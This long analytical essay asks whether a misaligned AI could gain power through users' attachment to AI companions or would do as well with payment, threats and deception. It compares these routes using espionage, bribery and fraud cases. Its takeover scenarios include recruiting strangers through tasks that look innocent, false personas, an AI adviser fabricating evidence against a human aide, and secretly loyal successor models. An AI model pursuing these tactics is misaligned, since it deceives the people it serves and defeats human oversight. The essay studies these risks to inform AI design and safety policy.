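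*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Banks of how users reacted when the developer of Soulmate, an AI companion, closed the service. A majority of the users studied regarded the closure as a death and tried to "rescue" their companions by recreating them on other platforms. A persona may therefore survive a developer's decision to end the product. But the users were copying the character, not the underlying model. If the original model had hidden aims from its training, a description of its personality would not necessarily carry them to a new model.

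Knox and colleagues present their links between companion design and social harm as hypotheses for others to test. In none of these cases did an official refuse to shut down a system known to be dangerous, which would be the worst form of the empathic shutdown problem.

### From protection to rights

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, the maker of the Copilot assistant, expects protectiveness toward AI to become a political movement. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (August 2025), he predicted that within two or three years developers could build an AI that convincingly seemed conscious, by combining existing techniques to give it a good memory, an empathetic personality, apparent desires and claims about its own experience. Some users would then defend their AIs and campaign for them. If an AI convinced people that it could suffer or had a right to stay switched on, they would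 demand legal protection for it, and nobody could easily prove them wrong.

Suleyman is chiefly concerned about the effects on people, including delusion, dependence, a bitter new political division and less attention to the rights of humans and animals. He dismisses the fear that runaway self-improvement or deception could emerge without anyone designing for it. His essay therefore supports the prediction that people will campaign for AI systems, but not the scenario in which a scheming AI benefits from the campaign.

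In a 2025 article in the journal *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino link belief in AI consciousness to weaker human control. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a newsletter essay, quotes their reasoning at length. They argue that human safety might one day require shutting down a whole class of AI systems, and that governments would have less legal room to do this if those systems had a right to survive. They compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is already complicated even though nobody believes that the bombs have rights. They also fear that people who think an AI is conscious will give it the goal of preserving itself, and that a sufficiently intelligent system with this goal would try to control humans or get rid of them. They recommend building AI systems that seem and function more like tools.

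Bengio has since put the point more bluntly, telling the *Guardian* that giving AI systems rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down", as Landymore reports in *Drive to Survive*. That is too strong as a general statement about law, which lets people defend themselves even against attackers who have a right to life. Alexander and Simon argue that US law would permit the reversible suspension of an AI with rights, and think the existing legal framework might even make an off-switch easier to impose.

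Still, a legal power to suspend an AI is of little use if politicians are afraid to use it. Attached users could also limit a shutdown without winning any rights for the AI. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, opposes letting people marry AI companions, arguing that a relationship that lasts only while the user pays and the company allows it is closer to a subscription than to a marriage. But Cheong wants the law to provide targeted rights and protections for needs that arise from intimate relationships with AI. If such protections included, for example, a long notice period before a company could withdraw a companion, they could slow a shutdown even in a country that had banned AI personhood.

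### Allies whom no AI directs

Nobody chooses the helpers in these accounts, whereas the AI in a takeover story chooses its proxies and the people who secretly hold property for it. The helpers don't have to meet each other or be known to the AI. One person keeps paying for an AI companion, another signs a petition against its withdrawal, as GPT-4o users did, and a third votes against a politician who wants to restrict such products. All of this is lawful, and most of it takes little effort.

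People attached to an AI also act for reasons that others can respect. A lonely person who opposes a law because it would take away a companion is defending their own interests as well as the AI's, so this kind of support is more plausible than the devotion a takeover would require. It is also harder to say when such support has become a danger, since a democracy is supposed to respond to what its citizens want.

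Companions are only one source of such support. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, lists them alongside medical breakthroughs and the automation of dangerous work. It also predicts that the economy, the military and daily life will come to depend on AI, so people would easily see what they would lose by restraining it. Someone who opposes restraint because AI found a treatment for their illness is not a cultivated ally, because their choice doesn't come from a relationship with an AI. But they would vote the same way as a cultivated ally, so an election result would not show how much affection had contributed.

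This support has limits. *The Closing Window* notes that job losses or criminal misuse of AI could turn the public against it. Ideally, the paper says, governments would restrain further development while letting people go on using existing systems. Users would then keep the companions they have, so attachment is a bigger obstacle to withdrawing a model that people love than to stopping the training of a more dangerous one.

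### Whether scattered attachments add up

Millions of people may love AI systems without giving any one system much power. These systems have different names, characters and owners, and a person devoted to one has no obvious reason to defend another. Companies might even welcome the withdrawal of a rival's product.

One reply is that selection could make these companions more alike. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues briefly that models that keep users engaged survive, while companies retire the others. A developer that sees customers stay with a warm, needy character has a reason to keep it, and competitors have a reason to copy it. Suleyman expects seemingly conscious AI to be easy to reproduce and therefore to spread widely. Without any AI having to plan it, the result would be many products that are good at keeping users, including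 some whose makers never set out to build a companion.

Developers also select in the other direction. Knox and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later removed the model from its main interface although some users had grown attached to it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, companies now usually modify their models to keep Sydney-like behaviour from emerging. *Persona Parasitology*, a post about "spiral personas" that spread between users and models, proposes that it would be evidence against strong selection if these personas still looked much the same in late 2026 and attracted the same sort of people. In a reply to the post, one reader doubts that the personas evolve in a Darwinian way at all.

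Even strong selection would mostly spread a style of behaviour. Companions that had all learned to seem vulnerable would not necessarily share an aim or act together. Their users would have a common cause only when a single decision threatened many companions at once, such as a law on all companion apps. Withdrawing a widely used model could have the same effect, because one company's general-purpose language model often runs companions with quite different personalities. The users of all those companions would then have a reason to object on the same day.

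The objection counts more against the claim that attachment would empower a misaligned AI than against the claim that it would weaken human control. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence without any AI deliberately seeking it. Knox and colleagues add that as AI companions take up more of people's social lives, people may have less influence on one another, which could keep a society's values from changing or make it easier for someone to manipulate many people through centrally controlled systems. Both could happen while users remained divided among a hundred rival products. But a misaligned AI would gain from this only if it was among the systems people were protecting, or if their opposition to restrictions also covered it.

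### If the defenders are right

The wish to protect an AI may not be a mistake, though warnings about AI rights mostly treat it as one. The book *AI and Consciousness* argues that nobody knows whether AI will be conscious, and that people will have made thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone finds out. Until then, affection would be a poor guide to which systems are conscious, because users might love one that felt nothing and ignore a conscious one with a dull manner. But a campaigner who defended an AI for bad reasons could still be right that it deserved protection.

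Suleyman's answer is the weakest. He says there is no evidence of consciousness in today's systems and calls work on the welfare of AI models "premature, and frankly dangerous", but without such work it would be harder to tell a mistaken campaign from a justified one. Knox and colleagues are more careful. They accept that some AI systems may deserve protection, and claim only that companionship creates pressure to protect them whether or not they deserve it.

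Hoel and Aguirre answer the objection by arguing that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even if today's leading systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because these systems increasingly resemble swarms. If they are right, today's campaigners for AI personhood are mistaken. But the argument depends on disputed questions about consciousness and would need rechecking for systems built differently.

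*On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* names two possible dangers of refusing rights to AI. A misaligned AI with no right to survive might be less willing to cooperate with people, and a conscious AI might suffer serious mistreatment. Alexander and Simon also expect advanced AI systems to cooperate less if people treat them as objects to delete at will. On this view, some protection for AI could make humans safer, whereas Bengio and Elmoznino fear it would make them less safe.

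The newsletter essay nonetheless supports their proposal to build more tool-like systems. Many of the signs that an AI might be conscious are tied to its ability to act as an independent agent, which is also what could make it dangerous. Systems with less of that ability would give people less reason to worry about either. The choice is harder for an AI that people already use and love. A reversible suspension would answer much of the moral case against shutting it down, because it would destroy nothing, but it would do little for a user who missed the AI every day and wanted it back.

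## The case that payment, threats and deception would serve as well

Sceptics about the need for loyal allies think an AI seeking power could get the help it needed faster from people who felt nothing for it. They can still accept that some people love chatbots and would defend them.

### One willing stranger

The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a scenario in which a superhuman AI starts with little more than an internet connection and builds its own molecular-scale machines. One step requires a simple physical task, so the AI has to find just one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool with a suitable story into doing it. That person does not have to understand the task's purpose. Yudkowsky guesses that the whole sequence might take about a week. He stresses that he made the scenario up, and that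 a mind running a million times faster than his would have more than 19,000 years of thinking time in that week to find a better one.

He does not say whether the AI would use payment, threats or deception, because the choice makes no difference for his purposes. The AI would switch to another method if one were blocked, and he compares it to a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to gain full control of a computer.

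In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) warned against picturing a superhuman AI as brilliant at chess and mathematics but no better than humans at persuasion. An AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could probably make people love it, but their love would be of little use in the plan he describes, because the AI asks only one person for one favour.

In 2023 a listener to the podcast Bankless called the AI's reliance on people a "pretty huge hole" in Yudkowsky's argument. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he replied that many humans would be glad to help, and joked that Microsoft's Bing chatbot already had its partisans. But he said people are extremely slow compared with such an AI, so it would want its own machinery. Getting humans to do things would probably be the fastest way to start, "and then you don't need the humans anymore". Yudkowsky expects an AI to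 have sympathisers, but in his account they do nothing that a paid stranger could not do.

This version of the argument depends heavily on the AI's ability to invent new technology. If molecular machines are impossible, or take years of experiments to develop, one helper and one week will not be enough. The AI would then need many people over a long period, and it is less obvious that it could rely on strangers.

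### Tasks instead of loyalty

A more general argument does not depend on the molecular machines. Any plan to gain power consists of tasks, and the AI only needs somebody to do them. Most tasks look innocent once the plan is split into small enough pieces. People rent offices, collect deliveries and set up computers for their employers every day, and none of these tasks reveals what the others are for. A helper who knows only one piece has no reason to object and little to tell an investigator.

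Strangers also have practical advantages over friends. A relationship may take months to build, and the AI can't be sure that the person will agree when it asks for something. An offer of money can work on the first day. If one person refuses, the AI can ask another, and it can approach thousands at once. AI agents can already recruit people on marketplaces such as the one described in Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

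Even an AI that is not good at inventing things might gain a lot of power through payment, threats and deception. One deliberately unimaginative plan from online discussions does not allow the AI to improve itself or make scientific discoveries. The AI acquires money, gets people to do what it wants through pay or other means, and uses the results to acquire more money and more people. It also keeps rival AIs from appearing. Eventually the people working for it take control, and it has them automate whatever it still needs humans to do.

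False identities would let an AI use the same method on people who would refuse to work for one. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. They changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's human users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had placed the same model's written arguments at around the 78th percentile. The two tests used different measures, but Linch suspects that tidy experiments understate what AI can do when it is free to lie. The people on the forum had no relationship with the accounts that persuaded them, but they only changed their opinions, which is much less than carrying out a task.

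The Reddit experiment also suggests why a product's persona might matter so little. Even if a company gives its assistant a cool and formal manner, a misaligned model could still introduce itself to a stranger as a friendly project manager. Unless training had removed the model's ability to play such roles, the company's choice would determine only the persona that customers see.

No author appears to have published this argument about persona design in full. Its parts come from Yudkowsky's chapter and from other accounts of takeover, such as Karnofsky's mixed list of recruiting methods and a similar list by Bengio and colleagues. Together they imply that removing a warm persona would remove only one of several ways to recruit people, because a misaligned AI that could no longer win people's affection would rely more on payment or deception.

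Writers on AI design have mostly discussed questions other than takeover. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the dangers of treating AI as human into five groups: false beliefs and misplaced trust, emotional dependence, loss of autonomy and skills, confusion about moral status and responsibility, and harm to institutions. A company could therefore have good reasons to make its products less humanlike even if doing so had no effect on the risk of takeover.

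Forethought's *The importance of AI character* links the chance of takeover to how an AI is disposed to act, specifically its obedience, honesty, cooperation and altruism, rather than to how warm it seems. Someone who doubts that warmth matters to takeover could therefore accept Forethought's view entirely. An AI that really was honest would not use false identities or hide the purpose of a job, so training for honesty could block several routes to power, whereas training for a colder manner would block at most one.

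### Trust earned by being useful

An AI might also gain influence over important people by being good at its job. A LessWrong post on persuasion gives the hypothetical example of a busy politician whose AI has given excellent advice for a long time. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then reports that a trusted human adviser is secretly working against the politician.

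The accusation is false, but everything the politician sees supports it. A think tank has published critical charts that an AI fabricated. Angry emails arrive from constituents, some of them real. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI presents the weakest arguments it can find. The politician is not certain and remembers times when the AI was wrong, but it has been the most capable adviser available, and ignoring it has had bad consequences.

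The politician never has to like the AI. The author thinks the AI would persuade people mostly through its record of success and its control over what they read. It could not convince anyone that one plus one is three, but it would only have to convince them of something slightly surprising on a matter where it had usually been right.

A critic of the post accepts much of the danger but doubts that it should be called persuasion. The critic argues that human experts, who are often biased, also advise politicians, and democracies have survived. The critic thinks the danger would come when decisions grew so complex that leaders had to defer to AI on nearly everything. The author replies that human advisers have had limited reach and politicians have done most of the important thinking themselves, whereas the same AI could advise many politicians and their staff, and summarise the documents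 they would need to check its advice.

Rival AI systems might expose such a lie. The author hopes they would, but can't rule out that the systems would cooperate with each other, or that a politician who saw two trusted systems disagree would just pick one. Politicians who responded by trusting no AI might lose to competitors who used it freely.

Experiments give this account some support, since they suggest that information persuades people more than personalisation does. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities, with more than 76,000 participants, 19 AI models and over 700 political issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that the models were more persuasive when they included more facts in their answers. Tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes and demographic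 group added little. But the study does not show that attachment would add little, because an AI can know someone's age and politics without having a relationship with them.

A politician who follows false advice from an AI adviser is an unwitting helper, and would probably stop on discovering the lie. Deception still matters for persona design because it doesn't require charm, which might even put a cautious official on guard. If a developer made the adviser dull, people would still rely on it as long as its advice was good.

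### Doing without people

An AI might also need human help only briefly, or not at all. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from a state's dependence on the people who work for it. If AI systems and robots did all this work and obeyed one leader, that leader could stage a coup without winning over human supporters. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, and the leader could later replace any humans who had helped.

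This account concerns AIs loyal to a person, but the argument also applies to an AI acting for itself. If a president could rule through obedient machines without supporters, so could an AI that had gained control of the same machines. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening, so the AI would not need many machines at first.

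The paper also describes how hidden loyalties could spread. The head of an AI company might order AI staff to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would do the same to their successors, until compromised systems were running military robots. A misaligned AI that did the company's research could try this on its own behalf, as Sable does when it shapes the model that Galvanic derives from it, and no human would have to know.

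Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss a case that combines a human coup with an AI takeover. People who believed that their AI was obedient might use it for a coup, succeed for a while, and then lose power to the AI. Their own ambition would make them useful to the AI, and they would not know that they were helping it gain power.

An AI acting alone would lack one advantage that the coup leaders have, which is holding office. A president can order the army to buy robots, and a chief executive can demand special access to a model, but someone must first put an AI in a position of control. The authors expect competition to push companies and armies towards automation anyway, in which case nobody would have to give an AI control out of fondness for it. But their scenarios require AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, widely deployed in governments and armies. They also count persuasion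 among the abilities that would help with a coup, so they do not expect people to stop mattering before it happens.

Other writers doubt that an AI could soon do without people. Power stations, factories and supply chains need constant maintenance, and an AI that disrupted human society before it could take over this work might lose its electricity within weeks. On this view, automating the economy is the slow part of a takeover and could take years. Those who disagree think a very capable AI with a few robots and solar panels could survive and slowly expand by itself.

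If the doubters are right, an AI would need a working human economy for a long time. It would still not need people's loyalty, because billions of people already work for strangers in return for money. Keeping people from turning against it during those years would be harder.

### Doubts that persuasion leads to power

Some sceptics go further and doubt that changing people's minds would give an AI much power, whether it used charm, argument or lies. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that AI is persuasive. In the AI Security Institute's study, conversations moved people's views by around ten points on a scale from zero to 100. But he argues that getting people's attention in ordinary life is much harder than persuading someone who is paid to listen, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

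Simon illustrates his point with an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that winning over one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI and about $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving would help a campaign, but it would not let one side persuade a whole country. However, the estimate covers voters whom a campaign has to seek out. People start conversations with chatbots themselves, often every day, so an AI trying to influence its own users would already have their attention.

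Simon also uses "persuasion" narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and he treats manipulation as separate. A shortage of attention would hinder a liar too, but his evidence is less relevant to what an AI could achieve by deceiving people, and irrelevant to what it could achieve by paying them.

In the October review, Linch raises a similar doubt about whether experimental results hold in the real world. In the donation experiment from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), one of the four that Clark describes, AI raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. But each donation was a fraction of a pound, and Linch thinks the result may not apply to larger gifts.

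If AI were as persuasive everywhere as it is in experiments, its effects should be easy to see outside the laboratory. Linch's impression is that these effects are weaker and rarer than the experiments suggest, with some notable exceptions. Linch gives this impression more weight than the experiments, so Linch's best guess is that current systems are less persuasive than professionals. Linch still worries about superhuman persuasion and does not argue that persuasion could never lead to power.

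A more lasting doubt is that political talent may have a low ceiling. Some sceptics suspect that politics is less like chess, where the best players are far ahead of everyone else, than like noughts and crosses, where nobody can play much better than a bright child. Famous politicians may simply have had lucky timing, as Lenin did. Salespeople seem to succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. Society is noisy and people resist hostile persuasion, so extra intelligence might bring rapidly diminishing returns.

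The sales example counts partly in an AI's favour, because software can easily make many attempts. Critics of the low-ceiling view also point to Lyndon Johnson, the American president, as an extraordinary political talent. They add that persuading a crowd differs from persuading one person. A politician has to give everyone the same speech, but an AI could spend fifteen minutes alone with each voter, agreeing with whatever that voter believed. The ceiling on persuasion might therefore be higher in private conversations than politicians' careers suggest.

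These doubts weaken the case for loyal allies, but they also weaken part of the argument that other means would serve as well, because deception and trusted advice both work by changing what people believe. If changing beliefs rarely leads to power, a misaligned AI would have to rely on payment, threats, hacking and automation. Persona design would again matter little for takeover, but for a different reason: winning people over by any method would achieve less than people feared.

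### What closing one route would achieve

That several methods exist does not show that they work equally well. Yudkowsky's AI can switch between payment, blackmail and deception without loss because it needs so little from the helper and is so much cleverer than everyone else. For a weaker AI, one method might work well and the others badly. Blocking the best method would then force it to use a worse one, which would give people more time and more chances to notice.

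The disagreement depends on how likely the AI's other routes to power are to succeed. Suppose that an AI can try three routes, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the developer closes one route, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. But if one of the other routes has a 95% chance, closing a 10% route lowers the total only from 95.95% to 95.5%. The AI has other options in both of these invented cases, but closing one route is nearly pointless only in the second.

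The sceptical argument therefore holds only if at least one alternative is likely to work and hard to guard against. A superintelligence that can invent its own machinery may well have such an alternative. This is more doubtful for an AI that is roughly as capable as people and would lose everything if its developer caught it. Banks can check payments, employers can check identities, and the target of a threat can go to the police. If such safeguards worked well, winning people's affection might be one of the less guarded routes left.

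The arithmetic also assumes that the AI can try every route and that a failure on one does not affect the rest. But a failed attempt could expose the AI and end all its plans, so a cautious AI would try only the route it thought best. Closing that route would lower its chances to those of the second best, while closing any other would make no difference. The value of a colder persona therefore depends on whether affection would be a misaligned AI's first choice, or at least an important part of it, and the sceptics have reasons to think it would not be.

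Their argument also has little relevance to slower losses of control, because it assumes an AI that chooses its methods and can change them. Users might oppose a restriction because they would miss their AI companions, and this can happen without any AI planning it. If those users cared less, there would be no scheming AI to turn to bribery instead. A colder persona could therefore make such a restriction easier to pass, even if it did nothing to stop a determined AI from hiring strangers.

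## What loyalty adds to money, threats and lies

A misaligned AI seeking secret help would be asking people to do what spies and corrupt employees already do for other people. Human recruiters have used affection, shared beliefs, money, threats and lies to get such help. Records of who helped them, and why, are the closest available evidence on whether loyalty gets a recruiter anything the other methods don't.

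### Why Americans have spied

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. She wrote the report for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies how trusted employees come to betray their employers. Coders working from public sources judged each person's main motive. The table groups people by when they began spying and leaves out a few who did it mainly for thrills or recognition.

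| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, which is closer to shared conviction than to attachment. Ingratiation, the wish to please a relative, friend or handler, is the closest motive to attachment. It was seldom anyone's main motive, but it played some part for 22 of the 67 people in the latest group, while money played some part for 37.

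Divided loyalties have become nearly as common a motive as money, though the change may partly reflect who gets prosecuted, since the latest group includes more people who leaked to the press, broke export controls or acted as unregistered agents of foreign governments. The decline of coercion is easier to explain. Herbig points out that foreign services once threatened people's relatives behind the Iron Curtain, or threatened to reveal that someone was gay, and both threats have lost most of their force.

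Of the 50 spies in the latest group for whom Herbig had pay data, 34 received no money. Loyalty explains only some unpaid spying. Across all three periods, the authorities caught about half of the unpaid spies before they could pass anything on, and only about a quarter went without pay because of an ideology or a tie to another country.

These figures omit spies whom the authorities never identified and people who refused to spy. They can therefore show what motivated people who agreed, but not which recruitment method is most likely to work.

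### What recruiters think holds a spy

Intelligence officers often sort motives for spying under the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the scheme to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal, argues that the scheme is no longer useful. He says it encourages officers to look for weaknesses to exploit, and does less to explain why people continue spying for decades than why they start.

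Burkett would replace MICE with six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, stay consistent with their earlier choices, go along with people they like, and copy what others do. Burkett's scheme gives more weight to the relationship than MICE does, though only one of the six principles is about affection.

His main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who went to the Soviet embassy in 1985 intending to sell some information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him, then told Ames that his safety mattered more to the KGB than anything else, and that to protect him it needed to know who might betray him. Ames wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. The story comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and he had reason to exaggerate his powers of persuasion. Ames also eventually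 earned an estimated $2.7 million, so trust added to the effect of the money without replacing it.

American recruiters in the Second World War had instructions not to try to buy people. Burkett thinks that rule lost much of its force in the Cold War, but he still warns against making a committed agent feel like hired help. He says coerced agents are worse because they are resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. These claims rest on professional experience and deserve some weight, but Burkett does not compare how agents recruited in different ways performed. The evidence for the six principles also comes from much smaller decisions than treason. Burkett illustrates one of them with a Boy Scout who offered Cialdini a circus ticket and then sold him two chocolate bars.

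### A theft that needed no loyalty

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support agents to copy customer records. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that the thieves took data on more than 69,000 customers and that Coinbase expected the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million. Some of the agents worked in India for the contractor TaskUs, where a source put wages at $500 to $700 a month. A man who claimed to be one of the hackers described a loose network of teenagers and people in their twenties, in which different groups coordinated online, handled separate parts of the job and agreed to split the proceeds.

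Customers suing TaskUs allege that one employee sold records for $200 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. If so, each record was worth about a third of a month's pay. The employee allegedly photographed up to 200 records a day and brought in supervisors and team leaders. TaskUs dismissed 226 workers in January 2025, but the plaintiffs claim the company could not identify everyone involved (Fortune, 2025). TaskUs has said the suit is without merit.

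After their bribery worked, the criminals turned to lies and threats. They posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) announced that the company had refused to pay and was offering the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

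The case supports the sceptics about loyalty, because strangers did great damage with the help of insiders who had no reason to care about them. But the insiders' task was simple and repetitive, and the scheme lasted only months. The plaintiffs date the copying from September 2024, and TaskUs dismissed staff the following January. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). Someone holding property for an AI would have to escape notice for much longer.

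### Affection as a way to get money

Romance fraudsters pretend to love someone in order to take their money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 23,159 complaints about romance and similar confidence frauds, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. It lists 89,129 complaints about extortion, with losses of only $122 million, or about $1,400 per complaint.

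Criminals did even better with lies that involved no courtship. In "business email compromise", they typically pose as a supplier, lawyer or colleague and redirect a payment. Losses across 24,768 complaints came to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The comparison with romance scams isn't quite fair, because companies and house buyers move larger sums than most lonely people have. These criminals also exploit existing trust, since the victim of a fake email from a lawyer pays because they trust the real lawyer.

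Romance scam losses are also very uneven. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* cites data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In the third quarter of 2025, some 11,200 people reported losing $398 million, an average of about $35,500, but the median loss was $2,218. So a minority lost far more than everyone else. If affection for an AI had similarly uneven effects, most people who loved it might do little for it while a few made enormous sacrifices.

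These victims show that affection can lead people to give up large sums without ever meeting the person they think they love. They are not cultivated allies in the full sense, because the fraudster has deceived them with a false identity. Losing one's savings to a supposed partner also differs from knowingly breaking the law for them.

### Five tests

A recruiter choosing between loyalty, money, threats and lies would care about how fast each works, what it costs, how likely the person is to report the approach, whether they act without being told, and whether they keep helping after exposure. The ratings below are rough judgements.

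| Test | Loyalty | Payment | Threats | Deception | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow | Fast | Fast, given something to threaten with | Fast for a simple lie | Fraud cases |
| Cost | Time and attention | Money, which leaves a trail | Low | Low | Spy and fraud cases |
| Risk of a report | Probably low once the bond exists | Moderate | High | Low while the lie holds | Mostly argument |
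| Acts unasked | Often | When initiative pays | Rarely | Rarely | A few cases, otherwise argument |
| Survives exposure | Sometimes | Seldom | Only while the threat holds | Rarely | A few cases |

Loyalty takes longer to use than money, threats or lies. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026) warns Australians that romance fraudsters sometimes wait months before showing what they want. The criminals who contacted the BBC reporter Joe Tidy made their offer almost at once. Tidy recounts in *'You'll never need to work again'* that they promised him 15% of any ransom if he let them use his work computer to break into the BBC. A human recruiter can manage only a few slow relationships at a time, but an AI could manage many, so the delay would matter less to it unless it had a deadline.

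Loyalty seems to cost little. Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years while living only on her government salary. Bribes can also be cheap relative to the damage they do, as Coinbase found. The bigger drawback of payment is that other people can see it. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work, and Burkett says this spending helped expose him. Banks can also stop money in transit. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI helped freeze 58% of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take.

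Much less is known about how often people report an approach. Tidy told his editors and later published the story. Others may have received similar offers and kept quiet, but there is no count of them. In Herbig's three groups, tips made up 22% to 33% of the known ways authorities detected spies, but a tip can come from a colleague or a former spouse as well as from someone the spy tried to recruit. The large number of extortion complaints suggests that people who receive threats often turn to the authorities, though criminals may also send far more threats than love letters. People would probably report a friend less readily than a stranger, but none of these studies measures the difference.

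Loyal people may help without being asked, but so may people who want money. Most of the spies Herbig studied volunteered. The share was highest, at 64%, among those who began in the 1980s, when money was also most often the main motive. The TaskUs employee who allegedly recruited her own managers also showed initiative, which payment per record rewards. Loyalty plausibly works better than payment when nobody can say beforehand what a useful act would be, though only argument supports this. For example, a devoted employee who heard that the company planned to replace an AI might warn it, whereas a hired helper would have no instruction to do so.

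Two of Herbig's cases suggest how loyalty might survive exposure. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer for the US Army, took no money for the classified documents he lent to an Israeli official between 1979 and 1985. The two men stayed in touch for decades. When the FBI came for Kadish in 2008, the official told him to lie, and he did at first, though he later pleaded guilty. By contrast, Tai Shen Kuo, who spied for China mainly for money, helped prosecutors convict James Fondren, a friend he had recruited, and Kuo's sentence fell from more than 15 years to five. But Kadish also had reason to protect himself, and two cases can't establish a rule.

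Both men knew they were helping a foreign government. Exposure probably damages loyalty more when the affection rests on a false identity. During 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which often begins with a message on a dating app or social media site. Of these victims, 78% had not known they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million, which suggests that many stopped paying once they knew. Someone attached to an AI companion would be between these two cases, because the companion they talked to every day would still exist, whatever its aims turned out to be.

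### How many people must keep the secret

The risk that someone reports the AI grows with the number of people who know enough to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI approaches 20 people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If loyalty lowered each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the chance that nobody does would rise to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With only one person, the same change would raise that chance from 95% to 99%.

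The risk of exposure grows with time as well as with the number of people. If each of the 20 people had a 1% chance of talking each year, the chance that all of them kept quiet for five years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A plan that depended on human allies for years would therefore need them to be very reliable, even if there were only a few.

But an AI that split its plan into innocent-looking tasks would give people less to report. If each stranger given such a task had a 0.1% chance of finding it suspicious and telling someone, the chance that 20 strangers all stayed silent would be about 98%. In this example, the AI is safer using 20 strangers who don't know the plan than 20 loyal friends who know all of it.

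Loyalty matters most when an AI can't divide the plan into harmless-looking pieces. For example, officials protecting an AI from an investigation would need to know what they were hiding and to trust one another. Loyalty adds little when the AI needs only a single errand from a stranger, as in Yudkowsky's story about molecular machines.

The calculation assumes that people decide separately, which they often wouldn't. A public warning about the AI could make all of its allies reconsider at the same time. Friends in a close group might also talk one another out of reporting, or one frightened member might persuade the rest to confess. The calculation also leaves out people the AI sounds out and rejects, some of whom might notice what it was doing.

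### Why a bribe needs trust

Payment often depends on loyalty, because a person who takes a bribe has to believe that the money will arrive and that the payer won't betray them. The criminals who wanted Tidy's help raised their offer to 25% of the ransom, and NDTV reports that they also proposed a "trust payment" of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000. They seem to have understood that a stranger's promise of a fortune was unlikely to persuade Tidy by itself.

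Paying in advance removes the helper's risk of not being paid, but the helper can then keep the money and do nothing. Threats also require some trust, because a blackmail victim has little reason to pay unless they believe that payment will end the matter.

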